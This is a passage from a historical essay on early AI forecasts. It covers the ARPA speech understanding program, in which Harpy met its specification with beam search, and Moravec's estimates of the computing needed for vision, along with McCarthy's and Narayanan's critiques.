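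McCarthy did accept that the field used demonstrations badly. Too often, he wrote, somebody programmed a computer to do something no computer had done before and published a paper announcing it, without identifying what made the program work or how far the method could be extended. The Georgetown-IBM demonstration fits this description closely.

The Science Research Council cut its support for artificial intelligence at most British universities after the Lighthill report. McCarthy never accepted that a lack of computing had held the field back. About thirty years later, he still wrote that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them.

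## The American speech understanding program and its compute budget, 1971 to 1976

In 1971, two years after Pierce's letter, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, started a five-year program on speech understanding. Like the Stanford researchers who had answered Pierce, its planners favoured a task with very little context. Unlike Dostert, Licklider and Papert, they fixed the vocabulary, the error rate and the amount of computing in advance, so anyone could check the forecast after five years.

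### The specification

ARPA had first asked for much more. *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (Science Applications, Inc., 1975) records William Woods's account of the request, which he gave at the workshop in November 1975. ARPA had brought together experts in computing, linguistics and phonetics and asked whether they could build, in three years, a system that understood 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and with background noise. After a couple of days they said no, but they thought they had a good chance of building a system in five years if it only had to understand 1,000 words, used a microphone instead of a telephone, and did not have to handle every regional dialect. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had written some of the first artificial intelligence programs with Herbert Simon, chaired the group.

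Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the group's goals:

| Item | Goal for 1976 |
|---|---|
| Speech | Connected, with no pauses between words |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative, with a General American accent |
| Sound | A quiet room and a good microphone |
| Adjustment | Slight tuning of the system to each speaker, and only natural adaptation by the speaker |
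| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, slightly selected |
| Language | A highly artificial grammar and a highly constrained task |
| Interaction | Graceful |
| Errors | Less than 10% semantic error |
| Computing | A few times real time on a 100-MIPS computer |
| Chance of success | Moderate |

A semantic error means the program acted on the wrong meaning. If it mistook "the" for "a" but still sent the right query to the database, the sentence counted as correct.

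Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, puts the compute budget at about 300 million instructions per second of speech (MIPSS), which would take a 100-MIPS computer three seconds to execute. The 100-MIPS computer was part of the forecast, and the PDP-10 machines at Carnegie Mellon executed fewer than two million instructions a second. On a 1-MIPS machine, a program that used the whole budget would have taken 13 minutes to process a 2.6-second question.

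Newell's group gave figures for the vocabulary, the errors and the computing, but required only that the grammar be highly artificial. A grammar that allows 30 possible next words and one that allows 200 both meet that requirement, although the second makes recognition far harder. Each team could therefore choose how difficult its test would be.

The artificial grammar was a deliberate substitute for context. In *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, a Rand Corporation report for ARPA, Turn (1974) proposed restricting the language because it was not practical to give a computer everything that listeners know. The language could, for example, have a few hundred words with one meaning each and rigid rules for combining them. With these restrictions, Turn expected spoken communication with computers to become technically and economically feasible in a few years.

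### Hearsay-I and Dragon

Raj Reddy, who had built the 100-word recogniser at Stanford, led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon. He estimated that the designer of a speech system faced between a million and a hundred million possible designs, because there were 10 to 15 major decisions, each with several workable options. The decisions affected one another, so the group could not settle them one at a time. It built a series of complete systems instead, and expected to throw most of them away.

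The first system, Hearsay-I, ran in June 1972. It consisted of separate programs for sounds, grammar and meaning, which communicated through a shared record of guesses called a blackboard. When one program proposed a word, the others tested it. The system always worked on the partial sentence with the best score so far, a method called best-first search. In one task, people spoke chess moves, and the meaning program used the board position to reject nonsensical interpretations before the system spent much time on them.

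Across a range of tasks, Hearsay-I got 69% of sentences and 45% of words wrong, using 3 to 15 MIPSS. On chess it got 21% of sentences and 7% of words wrong, using 2 MIPSS. The game itself explains only part of the improvement, since Reddy cites chess as a task for which the group had trained the system carefully. Still, the system also used less computing on chess, as one would expect if knowledge of the game eliminated candidates early.

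James Baker's Dragon, first demonstrated in April 1974, replaced the separate programs with a single network, in which each path was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence. Dragon measured the sound a hundred times a second. Each time, it computed the best path to each state in the network and discarded the other paths to that state, since whatever the speaker said next would affect them all equally. This technique, called dynamic programming, guarantees finding the path that best matches the whole utterance. Baker described speech as a Markov process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one, and later statistical recognisers built on this idea.

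Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, a much lower error rate than Hearsay-I's, but it used 14 to 50 million instructions per second of speech (MIPSS). It updated every state at every step, even states very unlikely to be part of the correct answer, so its computation grew in proportion to the size of the network.

### Harpy's network and beam search

Bruce Lowerre compared the two systems to find out which design choices mattered. His Harpy system, described in *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities and followed only a few of the best paths at a time.

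Most of Harpy's knowledge went into the network before anyone spoke. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar of Lowerre's that allows six sentences. Two are "please help me" and "please help us". The other four begin with "please show", continue with "me" or "us", and end with "everything" or "something".

1. A program called a compiler turns the grammar into a network of words. All six sentences share a single "please", which leads to "help" and to "show".
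2. It replaces each word with a smaller network of the ways people pronounce it. Each node now stands for roughly one speech sound.
3. It applies rules for the places where words meet. In "please show", for instance, the "z" sound at the end of the first word tends to merge with the "sh" that follows.
4. It finds parts of the network that occur more than once and merges them.

For the full task of 1,011 words, the result had 15,000 nodes, and a PDP-10 took 13 hours to compile it.

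Harpy first divided a recording of speech into segments, such as a vowel or a hiss. A recording had fewer segments than the hundredth-of-a-second slices Dragon used, so the search had fewer steps. It then moved through the network from left to right, scoring how well each segment matched the sounds stored at the nodes it could reach.

The example below uses invented penalties, where a lower total means a better match, and treats each word as one segment. The speaker says "please show us something" but slurs "show", so it sounds slightly more like "help" than "show". Harpy keeps every path whose total is within 4 points of the best.

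| Word | Totals | Limit | Paths that Harpy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | please: 2 | 6 | please |
| Second | please help: 2 + 3 = 5; please show: 2 + 5 = 7 | 9 | both |
| Third | help us: 5 + 2 = 7; help me: 5 + 6 = 11; show us: 7 + 2 = 9; show me: 7 + 6 = 13 | 11 | help us, help me, show us |
| Fourth | show us something: 9 + 2 = 11; show us everything: 9 + 7 = 16 | 15 | show us something |

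Harpy drops the "help" paths at the fourth word, because the grammar allows nothing after "please help us" and the speaker has not finished. It therefore finds the right sentence, even though that sentence ranked second after the second and third words. With a limit of 1 point instead of 4, Harpy would have discarded "show" at the second word and could not have recovered it.

If "show me" had also survived the third word, it would have led to the same "everything" and "something" nodes as "show us". Harpy would then have kept only the better route into each, as Dragon did.

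Harpy used a form of beam search. Lowerre set the width of the beam as a difference in score, not a fixed number of paths, so Harpy kept many paths when several had similar scores and few when one was clearly ahead. The programmers found a suitable width by trial and error. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes in the network.

In September 1976, Harpy met the specification. Its task was to answer questions such as "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?" about a collection of computer science abstracts. It made 5% semantic errors, got 3% of words wrong and used 28 MIPSS, about a tenth of the budget. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the program's steering committee, gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91%. A few sentences with a wrong word must therefore still have produced the right query.

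### Hearsay-II: separate programs on the same task

Reddy's group developed Hearsay-II alongside Harpy. Hearsay-II used the same grammar as Harpy but kept the blackboard and the separate programs, each of which responded when something it could use appeared on the blackboard. A scheduler chose the program to run next based on how promising its likely contribution was.

Erman and colleagues trace how Hearsay-II processed the spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which lasted 2.25 seconds. One program cut the sound into segments and compared each with 98 stored sound patterns. Another estimated what type of syllable the segments formed, and a third looked up words that contained such syllables. The lookup typically gave about 50 candidate words at each syllable. Across the test sentences, these lists included only about 75% of the words spoken, so Hearsay-II could not simply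 choose from them.

The system looked for short runs of words that matched the sound well and seemed to fit the grammar. It treated these as islands and extended them in both directions, in one case considering a sentence that began "Are Reddy and". The grammar predicted which words could come next to an island, and another program checked the predictions against the recording. This allowed the system to find words it had missed earlier.

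In one experiment, this method had an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% when the search had to begin with single words at the start of the sentence. But experiments at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and at Woods's company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, favoured some forms of left-to-right search over starting from islands. At SRI, Paxton (1976) tested combinations of search strategies on 60 simulated utterances in *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control*. Erman and colleagues thought the results differed because both these teams used single words as islands, which are much less reliable than runs of several words.

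Harpy was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same test sentences. Each step through its compiled network took so little computation that it could keep following doubtful paths for longer, while Hearsay-II had to abandon paths sooner and sometimes abandoned the right one. Erman and colleagues also point to two incidental advantages in Harpy's development: it had better rules for the places where words meet, and its builders had spent longer debugging and tuning it. But Harpy could recognize only sentences in its network, whereas the designers of Hearsay-II wanted a system that could also respond sensibly when a speaker departed from the grammar.

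### Why Harpy needed only a tenth of the budget

Dragon gives a rough idea of what Harpy's task would have cost without a beam. Dragon's largest test network, for a task with 194 words, had 2,356 states. If that task was the one that took 50 MIPSS, a search of every node in a network the size of Harpy's would have needed about

50 × 15,000 ÷ 2,356 = 318 MIPSS.

The result is probably close to 300 by coincidence, and Dragon's states are not quite the same as Harpy's nodes. But the calculation suggests that the budget was reasonable for an exhaustive search. Harpy used far less than the budget by skipping most of the network and taking fewer steps.

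It could afford to ignore so much because the grammar had already removed most of the possible sentences. The test questions for Hearsay-II averaged seven words. Without a grammar, a vocabulary of 1,011 words allows

1,011^7 ≈ 10^21

sequences of seven words. A later comparison of the systems gives the grammar an average branching factor of 33, which leaves about

33^7 ≈ 43 billion.

This grammar had categories such as "Author", "Topic" and "Year" where an ordinary grammar would have "Noun". Once a speaker had said "written by", Harpy did not need to consider the many other things that might follow in conversation. Its builders had put into the network the fact that people ask who wrote an article. Pierce had said a machine would need intelligence to supply such knowledge, but here people supplied it in advance for a single task.

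Newell's group had allowed for an artificial grammar, but in 1971 hardly anyone had experience with connected speech, so there was little basis for calculating how much computing it would save. Reddy later noted that this was one of the few cases in artificial intelligence where more knowledge made a system faster as well as more accurate.

The figure of 28 MIPSS leaves out the 13 hours of compiling. At 1 to 2 MIPS, compiling took as much computing as recognising between half an hour and an hour of speech, so in regular use it would soon have become a small share of the total. The human work is harder to count, because somebody had to write the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for joining words, and each speaker had to record about 20 training sentences. A new subject would have needed a new grammar.

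### The four final systems

Two other teams had complete systems when the program ended. Bolt Beranek and Newman's HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", answered questions about travel planning. The System Development Corporation (SDC) built a system for retrieving data. SRI's system never ran with a real recogniser for the sounds.

Dennis Klatt, who had tried with Stevens to read sentences from spectrograms, reviewed the competing systems in 1977. The table's figures come from Wayne Lea's fuller 1979 comparison, which Erman and colleagues reprint.

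| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error | MIPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II, strict grammar | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II, freer grammar | 22 | 1 | 46 | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the specification. With the strict grammar, Hearsay-II had an error rate of 9%, under the 10% limit, but its test was only 22 sentences, two of them wrong, from one speaker, and the goal had been many speakers.

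HWIM had by far the hardest language. With 196 options at each word instead of 33, there are about 260,000 times as many possible seven-word sentences. It also used a search strategy that guaranteed the first complete sentence it found would be the best it could find, which can require much more searching. HWIM went well over the budget of 300 MIPSS and still misunderstood more than half the sentences. Harpy, which also had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, needed only a tenth of that budget.

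The branching factor does not fully explain the error rates, since SDC's language was easier than HWIM's by this measure but its system made more errors. Of the four systems, only Harpy and Hearsay-II used training sentences from their speakers. The builders of HWIM and Hearsay-II also reorganised their systems very late. Nobody ran Harpy on travel planning or HWIM on the abstracts, so the table does not show how much of the difference in errors came from the programs and how much from the tasks.

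For the strict grammar, Erman and colleagues elsewhere give an average of 10 possible next words, or about 40 when they count only the choices that arose in the test sentences. The average depends heavily on how it is calculated because a few words, such as "about", could be followed by up to 300 different words, while most had far fewer successors.

### What happened with fewer restrictions

The Carnegie Mellon group also tested its systems under looser conditions. On about 100 utterances from the training data, Hearsay-II got 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's simple grammar and 42% wrong with a more complex one. Semantic errors rose less, from 16% to 26%, because the system could sometimes reach the right meaning without recognizing every word correctly.

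Another experiment with Hearsay-II varied the vocabulary and the grammar separately, using 34 utterances.

| Vocabulary | Grammar | Semantic error | Computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | Strict | 5.9% | 1.0 |
| 1,011 words | Strict | 11.8% | 2.0 |
| 250 words | Freest | 20.6% | About 3 |

With so few utterances, the percentages represent only two, four and seven mistakes, so their exact sizes mean little. But freeing the grammar added more errors and more computing than quadrupling the vocabulary did, and a forecast based on vocabulary alone would have missed this. Erman and colleagues suggest that grammar had the larger effect because the strict grammar concentrated most of the uncertainty at a few points, where the words on either side could settle it, while the freer grammar spread the uncertainty through the whole sentence.

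Harpy's results on strings of spoken digits separate context from other requirements. The group tested it under three conditions:

- With sound patterns from the person speaking, Harpy got 2% of digits wrong.
- With one set of patterns for everybody, it got 7% wrong. The test included 20 speakers, 10 of them new to the system.
- With everybody's patterns and a telephone, it got up to 11% wrong, depending on the noise on the line.

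If errors fall independently, Harpy would get a whole seven-digit telephone number right 87% of the time in the first condition, 60% in the second and 44% in the worst case of the third. As with Bell's digit machine, the vocabulary was the same throughout, so the rise in errors came from differences between voices and from the telephone. Newell's group had excluded both problems in 1971 by allowing the teams to tune their systems to each speaker and use a good microphone. Reddy reports in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* that the university did not demonstrate a recogniser for any speaker and a large vocabulary, Sphinx, until 1987.

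Memory was another obstacle. Harpy already needed 256,000 words of memory, and its network and the time to compile it grew quickly as the language became more complex. Reddy thought the existing design would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, the number ARPA had originally wanted. His group was working on a version called Locust, which kept the network on disk and fetched parts of it when needed. Locust ran the 1,011-word task on a minicomputer about as fast and accurately as Harpy did on a PDP-10, but the group had not yet shown that it could handle a much larger language.

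### Reddy's verdict and ARPA's decision

Reddy considered the program a success, calling it one of the few examples in artificial intelligence research of a five-year prediction that came true "on time and within budget". He had led the winning team, but the results support his claim, since Harpy met or beat the measurable goals specified in 1971. The forecast was good for the task that Newell's group had defined.

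That task was still far from anything the Defense Department could use. Harpy cost about $5 per sentence. It needed a tenth of the computing in the budget, but the group did not have the 100-MIPS computer in the specification. At 1 MIPS, a 2.6-second question would have taken 73 seconds to process. The user also had to know which sentences the grammar allowed, since Harpy looked for the closest match in its network even when the speaker had said a sentence outside the grammar.

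The restriction to an artificial grammar weakens the case Woods made for speech at the 1975 workshop. He cited an experiment in which pairs of people solved problems much faster when they could talk than when they had to write or type. But these people could phrase things however they liked and ask each other what they meant. The experiment does not show that speech would have the same advantage for someone who had to remember which phrasings were allowed.

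Money was one reason ARPA did not continue the program, and the agency had doubts about further funding before it saw the final results. At the same workshop, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, Major Carlstrom of the agency's computing office said that speech recognition was reaching a milestone just as funding was reaching "a very strained point". The program would end in another year, and he expected it would be hard to keep funding speech research at the same level. He had invited people from other government agencies partly to find out how much they might contribute.

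George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in 1975, wanted to cut back artificial intelligence research, and speech recognition in particular, according to *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991). The program ended in 1976 without a successor of the same kind. The Carnegie Mellon group stopped active development of Hearsay-II at the end of that year, a few months after assembling its final version.

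## Moravec's estimates of the computing that vision needs, and Moravec's paradox

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976), Hans Moravec argued that artificial intelligence needed about a million times more computing than it had. He wrote the essay four months before Harpy passed its test with a tenth of the expected computing. Moravec was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle navigate with a television camera. He compared the field with early aviation. Flight is very difficult with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. He thought researchers were spending years looking for efficient methods that might not exist, when faster machines would have let them try inefficient ones and improve them.

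### The calculation from the optic nerve

Moravec started with the layers of nerve cells near the retina, which biologists understood better than the rest of the visual system. These cells perform simple operations on small patches of the image, such as detecting an edge or a movement. He assumed that the brain's visual cortex does as much computing for its size as the retina.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the image as a million pixels.
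2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation. He therefore credited it with a thousand operations on each image.
3. The eye can process about ten images a second, which makes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each covering the whole image.
4. One such operation subtracts from every pixel the average of its surroundings, which brings out edges. On a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, this took a PDP-10 at least 10 seconds, even with carefully hand-written machine code. A million pixels is about 16 times as many, so the PDP-10 would need 160 seconds.
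5. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec then reduced the figure by a factor of ten, because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded it down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

Some of these steps are much more reliable than others. Anyone with a PDP-10 could check the 160 seconds, which at a million instructions a second comes to 160 instructions per pixel. The thousand operations are a guess based on the thickness of the tissue, because nobody knew what most of those layers did. Moravec also estimated that the same work in interpreted Lisp, the usual language of artificial intelligence, would take 10 to 100 times as many machines.

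### The calculation from neurons

His second estimate covered the whole brain and did not depend on what any of it was doing. He measured the power of a device by how many different states it could move to next and how quickly. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond. Many sequences of instructions have the same result, so he cut the total to at most 10 million bits a second. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change a thousand times a second:

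40 billion × 1,000 = 40 trillion bits a second.

The ratio is 4 million, which Moravec rounded to "about a million". In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he explained that this agreed with the figure of 100,000 for vision because the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A source of random noise would also score highly on this measure, because it moves unpredictably among many states, yet it computes nothing useful. Moravec himself noted that a processor would reach a trillion bits a second if one could rewire its 100,000 components for each new task. The brain's lead would then be a factor of 40 instead of 4 million. The 1978 version of the vision estimate also contains an arithmetic error, converting 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. Without the error, the estimate for the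 visual system would have been over a million computers, not 100,000.

### The ten-year forecast

Moravec compiled prices of transistors and small computers from 1950 onward and found that the cost of a given amount of computing fell tenfold every five years. He expected microprocessors to bring a hundredfold drop in the next five years, then another tenfold drop in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought the parts for a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy parts for a thousand such machines. In ten years, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million, "putting human equivalence within reach". He devoted much of the essay to a design for connecting that many processors.

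Moravec's later figures show how far off this forecast was. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that a typical research workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and provided about 1 MIPS, roughly the speed of a PDP-10. A million of these workstations would have cost $10 billion, ten thousand times the forecast. Part of the error was in the starting price, which covered a processor and some memory chips bought in bulk rather than a working computer. According to the same paper, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer by 1990, about what he had thought it cost in 1976.

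### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy wrote a reply within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he took Moravec's figures and dropped the requirement to keep up with the eye. A single still picture needs a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, so a PDP-10 could process it fully in

1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds,

or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. If brute force could solve vision, McCarthy argued, it should be possible to demonstrate the solution on one picture. He had not even applied Moravec's own tenfold reduction for skipping parts of the picture, which would have brought the time on a PDP-10 down to about four and a half hours.

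Nobody could give such a demonstration, because nobody knew which thousand operations to run or how to get from their results to the word "cup". Moravec had written that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", and McCarthy called this "simply false". McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times as much computing power, but he thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

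McCarthy was right on this narrow point. If speed had been the only thing missing in 1976, researchers would have had a program that interpreted ordinary scenes correctly but slowly, and no such program existed.

Speed still mattered, because researchers find methods by trying them. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec wrote that his vehicle's program needed several minutes for each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. He could not reasonably try many promising ideas, because they would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower. At McCarthy's figure of 44 hours per picture, a test on 30 pictures would have occupied a PDP-10 for about eight weeks.

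Neither man counted the computing a program would need to learn the operations from examples, as programs eventually did. At 160,000 seconds per picture, processing a million example pictures once would have taken about 5,000 years.

McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted. They disagreed mainly about whether a lack of computing power explained the field's poor results.

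### "Swept under the rug"

Moravec thought a lack of computing power was holding artificial intelligence back, and he accused his colleagues of avoiding the subject. He wrote that many people had suspected early on that computers were much too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better machines would soon make up the difference. When the results remained "embarrassingly sparse", researchers had "swept under the rug" the possibility that computers were still far too weak. He attributed this partly to wishful thinking and a feeling that nothing could be done, and partly to a fear that admitting the problem would make artificial intelligence look impractical and cost researchers funding. He also saw "scientific snobbery" among influential people who wanted the field to resemble theoretical physics, with a few laws of intelligence to discover and only trivial engineering to follow.

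The fear was plausible three years after the Lighthill report, but Moravec named nobody who had kept quiet for that reason. Newell's group had openly included a 100-MIPS computer in its specification, and ARPA funded the program anyway. McCarthy argued publicly that existing machines were fast enough, so he was not hiding a doubt either.

Moravec gave a different account in his reply to the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He called the attitude of McCarthy and his followers a minor reason for the shortage of computing power. The major reason, he wrote, was that the field had never had enough money for a supercomputer. It could not have bought a serious one even by pooling everything it spent on computers over decades.

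*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* estimates that a typical program had about 1 MIPS to run on from 1960 to 1990, because researchers' budgets per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing. Researchers had access to $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. A forecaster in 1965 who correctly predicted the price of computing but assumed that budgets would hold steady would have greatly overestimated how much computing a vision researcher would have in 1985.

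### The revisions of 1988 and 1998

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec replaced the optic-nerve calculation with one that began with the retina alone, where he could compare nerve cells with programs that did nearly the same job. The 1998 paper sets it out:

1. The retina reports about a million edges and movements for each image.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one of them.
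3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

This is much firmer than the thousand layers of 1976. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is the difficult step. In 1988 Moravec scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion operations a second. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gave 100 trillion.

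| Year | Basis | Computing to match the brain | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Optic nerve; neurons switching | 1 million MIPS | About 1986, for $1 million |
| 1978 | The same | 1 million MIPS | In a decade at great cost, cheaply by 2000 |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10 million MIPS | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 100 million MIPS | The 2020s, for about $1,000 |

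In 1978, Moravec assumed that vision takes a tenth of the brain. If that is right, his implied estimate of the computing that vision needs rose from 100,000 MIPS to 10 million MIPS.

Anders Sandberg, who also commented on the 1998 paper, doubted that the retina was a good yardstick, because it is flat, highly regular and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own rough estimate, based on the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer program to compare it with. He thought his estimate could be too high or too low.

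Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no independent measure of that efficiency. A tenth or a thousandth would have been just as easy to believe, so the comparison supports his estimate very little.

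### Why the dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec attributed the later dates mainly to a change in the kind of machine he expected researchers to have. He recalled that in the 1970s he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon program, spending a few billion dollars to connect a million microprocessors. (The 1976 essay gives the figure as a million dollars.) By the end of the decade it was clear that no such project would happen. He then thought that an effort as large as that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too, and asked instead when an ordinary researcher could afford the computing.

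From 1976 to 1998, Moravec's expected date moved by about 40 years, from 1986 to the mid-2020s. At the rate of improvement he measured in 1976, the hundredfold rise in required computing accounts for roughly 10 of those years, and the drop in the price he had in mind, from $1 million to $1,000, accounts for roughly another 15. The remaining 15 or so came from his low starting price and from expecting prices to fall faster than they did.

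In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), written from the manuscript, McCarthy complained that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers involved "wishful thinking". Moravec wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that his time scale was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

The last hardware forecast has held up well. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s and noted that an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, has similar raw power. Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second is at the bottom of that range. An H100 costs far more than the $1,000 he predicted, but that is a small error for a forecast made a quarter of a century ahead.

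### Whether the estimates leave out context

The retina calculation includes only the most local context. A cell that detects an edge compares a point with its neighbours, and the 100 instructions cover that comparison. The retina does not use wider context, such as the fact that an object standing on a saucer is probably a cup.

When Moravec scaled his estimate up from the retina to the whole brain, however, he included all the tissue that deals with the scene and with general knowledge. This works as long as the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec wrote that most of the brain remains mysterious, but its neurons seem to work about as hard as those of the visual system. If that is right, the estimate covers the computing needed to use context, even if we don't know how the brain uses it.

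Context also affects how much computing a program can save by skipping parts of the picture, for which Moravec allowed a factor of ten in 1976. A program needs some idea of what is in the picture to know which parts it can skip. Minsky and Papert's programs used knowledge of blocks to check tens of possible lines, when a blind search might have considered thousands. That is roughly a hundredfold saving, and McCarthy also called for a bigger reduction than Moravec's. A machine that knew more about the world might therefore need much less computing per picture than Moravec calculated.

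Moravec's estimates do not cover how a machine would get this knowledge, though he knew it would need some. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that a robot entering a new kitchen would have to know the expected shapes and probable contents of the counters, and how much force it takes to turn a tap. In 1998 he estimated the storage at one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. He also predicted that factories would train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own. But he never estimated the total training compute or asked where the examples would come from. Erdil's figures give an idea of the amount of compute. A brain that performs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, does 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in total.

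Moravec's evidence that progress follows computer speed came from chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson objected that many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by a program's knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster machines to solve those problems. Moravec replied that human intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", a teraop being a trillion operations a second. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge, Moravec answered that computing set the pace "under current circumstances". He accepted that bigger systems would need far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

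Moravec's list of achievements in computer vision fits Hanson's objection. In the 1998 paper, he reported that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse sense of the space around it, and 10,000 MIPS to let it find known three-dimensional objects in a pile. In all these tasks the program locates something its programmers described in advance, and faster computers did bring steady progress. The list does not include naming whatever is in an ordinary photograph, which had been Papert's goal in 1966.

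### The paradox and its explanation

Moravec had observed by 1978 that computers did worst at what people do most naturally, "such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". In the famous version, from *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

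*The Universal Robot* describes the experience behind Moravec's paradox. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. But the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Nearly twenty years later, two of Carnegie Mellon's chess computers were among the hundred best players in the world, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

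Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. These skills don't seem impressive because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, which makes it seem harder than it is. Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

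If this is correct, it accounts for a good part of the early errors in vision.

### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the paradox in January 2026 in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, pointing out that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all kinds of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI.

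He argues that people who find the paradox obvious are thinking only of tasks that interest AI researchers. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, and nobody writes papers about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each kind: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Of the 50 tasks that are easy for people, half are easy for AI and half are hard, so how easy a task is for people doesn't predict how easy it is for AI. But if the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both are left out, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI.

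Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in closed domains with fully specified rules, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, and broke down quickly on real problems. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is supposed to be one of the hard things for computers. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that is easy for machines. He suggests that it matters more whether the domain is closed or open, and whether there is a quick and accurate way to check the answers. The paradox also failed as a forecast for vision, where object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 with ideas that researchers had largely worked out before *Mind Children* appeared.

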